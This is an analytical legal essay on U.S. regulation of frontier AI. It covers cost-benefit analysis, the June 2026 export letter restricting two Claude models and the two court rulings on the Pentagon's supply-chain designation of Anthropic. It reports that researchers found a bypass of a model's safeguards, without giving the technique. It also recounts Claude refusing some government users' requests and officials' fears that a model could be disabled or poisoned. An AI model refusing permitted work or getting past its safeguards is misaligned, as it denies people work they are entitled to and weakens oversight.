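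In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue against cost-benefit analysis because whatever has a price dominates the decision. An analyst can total a company's compliance costs to the nearest million but describes the averted disaster in words, and officials remember the number. They also object to discounting deaths as if they were money. A catastrophe that would cause $500 billion in damage a century from now counts as $26 billion today at a 3% discount rate and less than $600 million at 7%, so an agency using the higher rate should refuse to spend even $1 billion now to prevent it with certainty.

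That is a powerful objection to using 7% for distant harms, and the 2003 circular partly accommodates it by letting agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. The objection has less force for frontier AI, because most of the dangers that regulators worry about would arrive within a decade, and over that period the choice of rate changes the result by less than a factor of two.

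The bias toward what can be priced is also less one-sided for AI than for the pollution rules that Ackerman and Heinzerling mostly had in mind. A power company knows what a filter costs, but no one can calculate the cost of losing a medicine that a delayed model would have helped discover. The largest cost of an AI rule may therefore be as hard to price as its largest benefit, and an agency could err by regulating too much or too little.

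Break-even analysis handles this better than a full comparison because it keeps the unknown probability visible. Its weakness is that the result depends on the assumed size of the loss. If the department put the cost of a catastrophe close to the end of civilization at $500 trillion, a $2 billion rule would break even by removing a one-in-250,000 yearly chance of it. No test of a model could detect a difference that small, and almost any restriction would pass the break-even test. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that when extreme losses are likely enough, the expected loss can be infinite, which makes the ordinary calculation unusable.

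Greg Leiserson of New York University's Tax Law Center has reached a similar conclusion about tax and safety-net rules. His October 2026 proposal, described in The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* (2026), would end cost-benefit requirements for them. He argues that the method's conventions don't fit these rules and that forcing them to fit slows and distorts rulemaking. The argument is weaker for AI because a tax mostly moves money from one person to another, whereas a delayed model and an epidemic are both real losses, and someone has to decide how much of one to accept to avoid the other. For the example rule, the department would do better to use a loss figure it can defend, such as the cost of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, and describe the worse possibilities without putting numbers on them.

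## Acting through export controls: the June 2026 order against two Claude models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two frontier models without proposing a rule or taking public comments. It sent a letter to their developer, Anthropic, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which frees the department from most of the procedures and judicial review described so far. The Act does not cover use by Americans at home, yet Americans lost access to one of the models for almost three weeks because of the letter.

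### What the export statute exempts

Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the department's work under the Act from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. A developer therefore cannot use the APA to challenge an export control on the grounds that officials skipped public comment, explained their decision poorly or had little evidence. The two exceptions concern penalties. The department must offer a company a formal hearing before fining it for a violation.

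The exemption also removes section 706 of the APA, on which Chief Justice Roberts based *Loper Bright*. Government lawyers could therefore argue that judges should defer to the department's interpretation of the export statute. The argument might fail, because Roberts also relied on the courts' traditional duty to interpret the law for themselves.

Many export controls apply to items on a published list. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, can also send a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a license for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once and binds only its recipient. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China. It keeps them private and often follows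 them with a public rule. For example, Nvidia received a letter in August 2022 covering two of its best AI chips, and a general rule on advanced chips came out that October.

No published control covered Anthropic's models in June 2026, so the department used a letter. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation".

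### Eighteen days in June

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on June 2, 2026. It directed agencies to set up, by August, a classified process for measuring what new models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefense. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order stated that it did not create any mandatory licensing requirement.

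Ten days later the department acted against Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful version that Anthropic had given to selected partners. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had warned officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that the letter required a license before Anthropic gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

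On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and government agencies use Mythos again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", in a passage quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

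The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30 after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Its letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Customers regained access to Fable on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the arrangement a fragile truce.

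The June 30 letter resembles the informal pressure Ball worried about with reporting rules. Anthropic's promises cover models it has not built yet, and no published rule requires the same promises of anyone else. If officials dislike how the company handles its next release, they can threaten another letter.

### Two accounts of the evidence

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the weakness in Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks considered the weakness serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export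 controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. After reviewing a demonstration and a report that it believed lay behind the order, the company concluded that the technique worked only in narrow circumstances and had found a few minor, already known software flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. It also said that testers from the American and British governments and private organizations had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before release without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic added that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, so applying the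 same standard generally would stop nearly all new releases.

Both sides accept that someone got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much that person gained. A fairly simple experiment could have settled much of the dispute. Testers could have given the same tasks to Fable with the bypass, to Fable without it and to several rival models. Restricting Fable alone would have achieved little if the rivals had done as well as the bypassed Fable, and Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 would have failed if they had done much worse. The government has published no such test. Fable returned with tighter safeguards, which fits the government's account, but Anthropic might have accepted them to stop losing sales, even if it thought them unnecessary.

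The government's public reasons also differed from the legal ground in its letter, which concerned foreign military intelligence. In an ordinary APA case, *Chenery* would have kept the government from relying on those public reasons in court. Semafor reported that officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern fits the letter better and could support a control on Mythos aimed at particular partners, but it hardly explains why a Canadian could not use Fable.

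In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department which standards and "evidentiary thresholds" it had applied, who had tested the models, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. These are close to the questions a judge would ask under *State Farm*. Because of the export statute's exemption, members of Congress had to ask them by letter, and they requested a reply by June 26.

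### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter relied on: section 4817(b)(1) of the export statute, which covers emerging and foundational technologies, and 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on military intelligence.

Under Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, agencies first work together to identify emerging or foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security". This process must include a notice and comment period. Commerce then controls those technologies, and may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

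The second step plainly allows an "is informed" letter, but only for a technology that has gone through the first. The APA exemption doesn't excuse the department from this notice and comment period, because Congress put the requirement in the export statute itself. A 2018 notice asked for comments on which emerging technologies the agencies should identify, and it listed AI among the broad categories. The government could cite that notice, but it did not identify any technology. The government's better argument is that "interim" controls would be little use if officials had to finish a slow process before imposing them. That is a sensible reason for Congress to change the section, but the current text limits the controls to identified technology.

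The bureau explained in the Federal Register that it created the military-intelligence rule in 2021 to carry out an instruction in the Act about foreign military intelligence services. The rule lets the bureau require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence end use or end user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces. A military-intelligence end use is helping to develop, produce, operate or maintain certain military items in support of such an organization. The bureau reviews these license applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic could not have expected to get a license easily.

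A model that can find and exploit software flaws would interest Chinese or Russian military intelligence, and the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the public evidence gives some factual basis for finding a risk. The letter's breadth is harder to justify, because it covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Germans, whatever they wanted to do with the models. Commerce could reply that an intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in any country. That would justify a control covering more than users in China and Russia, but it's a weak reason to require a license for a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own offices. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using this rule worldwide.

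### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both provisions apply only to an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. Sending someone a copy of a model's weights fits those terms fairly well. But Anthropic's customers never receive a copy. They send requests to a model running on servers that Anthropic controls and receive its answers.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control:

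| Target of the control | Foreign nationals affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Users who get help with, for example, a cyberattack | The answers must be necessary to develop or use some other controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every user | Remote use of software has traditionally not been an export |

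The table includes employees because, under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein thinks weights are the easiest target to defend legally, but he warns that controlling them could bar researchers Anthropic needs to fix its safeguards.

He found the government's framework "facially plausible", mainly because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify as technology. A ban on all foreign use would then be a precaution, and whether it was justified would depend on how well Anthropic's safeguards worked.

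Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The essay compares a hosted model to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of effort, but the rule still leaves object code out. Commerce could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on huge numbers of its answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this practice. The essay replies that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with Fable a release, since the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make sharing object code one. It also rejects the theory about dangerous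 answers, because the letter named the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone develop.

The department's own past advice points the same way. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls when the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on these opinions widely and that they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, which would be an odd thing to do if the existing statute already covered it. (A bill that only one chamber has passed is modest evidence of what an older law means.)

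Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both doubted that remote use is an export, and Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter. Now that the letter is public, the essay has the better argument about ordinary customers, because Commerce named the models and required a license for access to them without tying the control to particular dangerous answers. A narrower letter covering weights, or specified kinds of help with cyberattacks, would have had a much better chance in court.

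The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on an exception for software that is already widely available to the public. This is doubtful because Anthropic had never let the public download Fable, although many people could use it.

### What a judge could still review

Courts can still hear some challenges to export controls despite the exemption. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit concluded that a nearly identical exemption in an earlier export statute still allowed judges to hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their authority.

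Lawyers call the second kind an ultra vires claim, and it is hard to win. In 2025 the Supreme Court described it as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The challenger generally has to show that an agency went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. In the classic case, from 1958, a labor board put professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers without letting the professionals vote, which the statute expressly forbade. Showing that Commerce misread "export" might not be enough, because that would be an error of interpretation and the statute does not expressly exempt remote use.

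Section 4817 contains one prohibition that might help. Commerce may not use the section to control technology described in section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" such as publications and films. The Harvard essay treats this protection as a limit on economic sanctions but not on export controls, overlooking its inclusion in the section the letter cited. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of the same protection.

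A challenger would still have to show that it covers a model. The Treasury Department interprets it as protecting only material that already exists, whereas Fable generates each answer on request. The prohibition also applies only to controls under section 4817, so Commerce could use the military-intelligence rule instead.

A constitutional claim about fair procedure might have a better chance of succeeding. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. Although the statute barred judicial review of the president's decision, the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it before the order. Anthropic says it received a letter without details and some verbal evidence. The government would reply that Ralls already owned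 its projects, whereas nobody has a constitutional right to export, and that officials may act first and explain later in an emergency. Even if Anthropic won, it might get only the evidence and a chance to respond, and the department could then reach the same decision.

Developers could also argue that the controls restrict speech or punish a company for its opinions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the second argument some support when he welcomed the order as vindication of the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic, over which the company was already in court. But Lutnick signed the letter, so a challenger would have to connect his decision to a motive to punish the company. The major questions doctrine might also help a challenger, although *Learning Resources* left unsettled how it applies to foreign affairs.

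A company could ignore the letter and raise these objections in a penalty hearing or a criminal trial. Few would, because willful violations of the export statute carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### Two lawsuits and no ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable, and it asked the judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use the model, which was "integral" to its platform, and that the order exceeded the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also made the informational materials argument.

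Legion dropped *Legion Legaltech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided whether using a hosted model is an export. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

If Legion had continued its case, the government would have argued that it was moot, meaning that a court had nothing left to decide. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit dismissed an appeal over export licenses as moot because the State Department had ended its policy of denying the company's applications. Legion would have had a decent answer in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), where the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List after the government had taken him off it, because the government had not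 shown that it wouldn't put him back. Lutnick had expressly kept the power to restore the controls. But a company that has its access back has little reason to pay to litigate the question, and the department can use the same theory again with no ruling against it.

In the second lawsuit, filed around September 1, a nonprofit ethics watchdog sued the administration for failing to hand over records about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. No ruling was known as of early December 2026. The export statute's exemption does not cover the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The government can still withhold classified documents and much of the information it collects through export licensing. The suit could reveal who reviews models and by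 what criteria, but it could not overturn a restriction.

### Speed and secrecy without published standards

Sometimes the government needs to act this quickly. If a bypass gave attackers a working cyberweapon, a year of notice and comment would be too slow, and publishing the evidence could teach other people the technique. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, said the department had addressed its concerns about Mythos in "just two weeks". The department could also have issued a rule quickly under the good cause exception, but it would have had to defend that rule under the APA.

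The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". It complains that nobody outside the government knows what made Fable too dangerous to release or what made it safe again. Cato opposes requiring AI models to be approved the way drugs are, but it considers the June process worse in some ways, because a formal licensing agency has to give technical reasons and let companies appeal. It also expects an informal system to punish companies that are out of political favor.

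Legion was in court within 11 days, so Cato goes slightly too far when it says that nobody has any way to question these decisions. But Cato is right about the lack of standards, and the problem affects more than one company. On the day the department partly released Mythos, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a short list of partners at the government's request. Axios reports that OpenAI called such government reviews unsustainable. A developer planning its next model in July 2026 knew that officials might hold it back, but had no test it could run beforehand to see whether they would.

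The department could publish its standard without revealing the technique. It could say how serious a bypass has to be, whether it compares a model with rivals already on the market, how long a developer has to fix a problem, and who decides when the fix is good enough. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the export control list for items the bureau has not yet classified. An entry there could set the same technical threshold for every developer. Just Security also calls for public guidance, but warns that Commerce may have no alternative to private, one-off orders while the administration resists broader safety rules.

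The export statute could not support the example rule in any case. Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from its foreign users. A developer that verifies its users' nationality could comply with a similar letter and keep serving Americans, so the department's power over domestic releases will weaken as companies build such checks. If the department then ordered a developer to cut off Americans as well, the order would plainly fall outside the statute, and the developer could bring the kind of claim the exemption leaves open.

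## How two courts reviewed the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. A federal judge in California struck down one designation on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other on September 25. No court ruled on the June 2026 export order against the company.

Both cases concern what the Pentagon (now officially the Department of War) buys, not whether a model is safe enough to sell. The government has far more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, and the Pentagon thought Anthropic's safety restrictions were too strict. But the judges had to decide whether the evidence fit the words of a statute and whether officials had given their real reasons, and a challenge to the example rule would raise both questions.

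### A contract dispute and two designations

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That fall the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI.

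On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation, that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and that the decision was final.

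Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The two statutes he used have similar but not identical definitions of supply chain risk:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
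| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court, under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Congress passed the first statute after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks, according to an essay in Lawfare. The second dates from 2018. Under both, the Secretary must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

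### The four-page memorandum

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon's record "slim". The record's only analysis was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation.

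Michael's claim was wrong. Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. Government lawyers then stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. By their account, Anthropic differed from other developers only because the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

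Lin held that distrust did not satisfy § 3252. She read the statute's definition as covering covert hostile acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon's other evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to it. Even with "maximum deference", Lin saw no basis for suspecting sabotage.

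She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had signed a statement that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record discussed any such measure. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to give congressional committees that discussion, but his six identical letters omitted it. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The Pentagon's lawyers answered that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Michael's memorandum had not included that reason. The Pentagon's own regulations also called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael had written it instead.

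The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because nobody could be sure that Hegseth would have made the same decision with better information. She concluded that the designation was both contrary to § 3252 and arbitrary and capricious under *State Farm*.

### Reasons written after the decision

The main exception to courts' habit of accepting an agency's stated reasons comes from *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the census and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court accepted that a secretary could reasonably add such a question. But the record showed that Ross had wanted it from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it. Five justices found the voting rights explanation contrived and sent the decision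 back. An agency can therefore lose in court over a defensible decision if it conceals its real reasons.

Lin found similar signs of pretext in the Pentagon's record. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael dated his memorandum the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday. The Pentagon had not documented any supply chain concerns about Anthropic before that week, even during the 18 months of vetting that led to the company's Top Secret facility clearance. The government's account of the danger also changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates.

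The government cited a 2022 Supreme Court decision on immigration policy to argue that an official may favor an outcome before the formal process starts. Lin accepted the principle but noted that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering.

Judge Lin also admitted one piece of evidence from outside the administrative record. On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". Judges may look beyond the record when a challenger shows bad faith, and Lin treated pretext as the standard example. She said she would have reached the same result without the email.

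Lin found it contradictory that Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security. This is less contradictory than she suggests, because a military that depends on a product has more to lose if the supplier can restrict it. The Pentagon could sincerely think Claude both essential and risky. But that argument supports a fear that Anthropic would refuse to help with something, whereas the Pentagon needed evidence that Anthropic would commit sabotage.

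### Constitutional holdings and the remedy

Lin's constitutional holdings are separate from her APA holdings, so the government would have to get both overturned to win completely. On the First Amendment, she found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the criticism, and it could not. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

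She held that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a security threat and cut it off from federal work. The government had shown no emergency that would justify acting first. A short exchange beforehand could have corrected Michael's mistake about access to deployed models.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers. She ruled for the company against the Pentagon and eight other agencies that had ordered their staff to stop using its products. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorized it.

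Government lawyers asked Judge Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon without vacating it. She refused because the Pentagon had violated the substance of § 3252 and had not shown that vacatur would harm anyone, even though her preliminary injunction had already blocked the designation for five months. She contrasted the case with *Hesai*, in which the D.C. Circuit found in August 2026 that the Pentagon had labeled a company a "Chinese military company" without proper notice. Because that error was only procedural, the court left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected the error. Lin also granted a permanent injunction, since vacatur would not stop agencies from carrying out the president's order. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

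Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a legitimate reason not to buy Claude, but it is a poor reason to apply § 3252's harsher label unless the supplier is also an adversary.

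### The D.C. Circuit and the broader statute

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude under § 4713. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The 2018 Act has its own standard of review, which closely resembles the APA's. The court must strike down an exclusion that is arbitrary, unlawful or without substantial support in the record. The majority added that national security assessments call for "more deference", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case.

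Courts have long shown such deference. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a laborer at a submarine base lost his job because the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Supreme Court said that outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess a prediction about who might endanger secrets. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it accepted the government's judgment that even peaceful help to terrorist groups frees resources for violence. The Court did not require proof of every step in that argument, but it also said, in a passage Lin quoted, that national security concerns do not justify judges giving up their role.

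Katsas interpreted § 4713 mainly from the ordinary meaning of its verbs. He took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. Neither requires bad intentions, so he focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a supplier that prevents the Pentagon from using its product in some way by controlling how the product works can be a supply chain risk, even if the supplier is open and well-meaning.

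The Pentagon did not need much evidence to satisfy a definition that broad. The majority relied on three facts:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from performing certain tasks.
- Those restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once.
- A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

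Lin's account makes the second and third facts look weaker. The refusals she discusses involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the government one. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection to the operation. These facts would be poor evidence of planned sabotage, but they are better evidence that a supplier's choices can affect what a model will do, which was all the majority's definition required.

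The two courts also treated the unpredictability of AI models differently. Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution of principles, which Amodei says gives it "identity, character, values, and personality". The majority let the Pentagon count the resulting uncertainty about Claude's behavior against Anthropic. Lin considered all large models opaque and thought the Pentagon could manage this by testing each version. The majority's concern was reasonable, because testers can try only some of the situations in which a model might refuse a request. But other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so unpredictability alone does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Claude.

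Anthropic's constitutional claims also failed. The majority held that prompt notice, followed by a fair chance to contest the exclusion, satisfied due process. Section 4713 lets the Secretary delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep providing Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with such urgency.

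The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. An extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) gives the timeline behind this finding. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years, and Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, yet the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only after Anthropic rejected the "all lawful uses" clause.

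Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not reach the First Amendment. She concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. She also warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a certain manipulator as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Henderson thought Anthropic did fall within the definition. The summary appears to have dropped a "not".)

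Henderson has the better reading, though it is close. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific examples before it. On the majority's reading, almost any software license would create a risk, since a supplier that limits the number of users also "denies" a use. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. In the majority's favor, Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and it wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary" in the earlier statute.

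### Why the courts disagreed

The statutes' different wording explains much of the disagreement between the courts. Katsas could not easily have upheld a designation under § 3252 with the same reasoning, because he would have had to call Anthropic an adversary. But the wording did not make opposite results inevitable. Henderson read the broader statute much as Lin read the narrower one, and Lin's findings on pretext and the missing alternatives did not depend on the definition. The D.C. Circuit majority upheld the exclusion even though Anthropic's lawyer had also said at the May argument that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

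The facts in the two cases were largely the same, but Lin reviewed more of the government's actions. Her case included the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors, while the D.C. Circuit could review only the exclusion under § 4713. Anthropic's refusal to sign is a good explanation for why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but a bad one for why the housing finance agency also had to stop or why a boot supplier could not buy Claude for its accounts department. Retaliation explains those measures better. Lin could therefore be right about the measures that only she reviewed without contradicting the D.C. Circuit, but the two courts still conflict over the designations themselves.

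The two courts also treated causation differently. Lin found that speech was a substantial motive, so the government had to prove it would have acted anyway. It did not have to prove this under the majority's reasoning, because the majority found no causal connection. A filing in Lin's court weakens the majority's account. In it, the government said it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. If that was the real concern, signing the clause would not have resolved it.

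Deference also made a large difference. On April 8, the same three D.C. Circuit judges had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case proceeded. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Less than two weeks earlier, Lin had blocked the government's actions, which Anthropic estimated could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

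Supreme Court precedent leaves room for either approach. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite Trump's earlier calls to keep Muslims out, because the policy had a plausible security justification. The Court was much less trusting in the census case a year later. Just Security observes that neither case settles how courts should review an agency that invokes national security when its record suggests pretext.

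Some of the difference is probably due to who the judges were. President Biden appointed Lin, and President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed to the D.C. Circuit, agreed with Lin about the kind of conduct Congress had in mind, so party alone does not explain the votes. Two rulings and four judges are too few to separate the effect of deference from the effect of the individual judges.

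### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on October 13. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. If it agrees to rehear the case, it will ordinarily vacate the panel's judgment while it reconsiders. No decision was known as of early December 2026.

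The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A final judgment normally makes such an appeal moot, so the government would need to appeal the August ruling. No such appeal was publicly known by early December.

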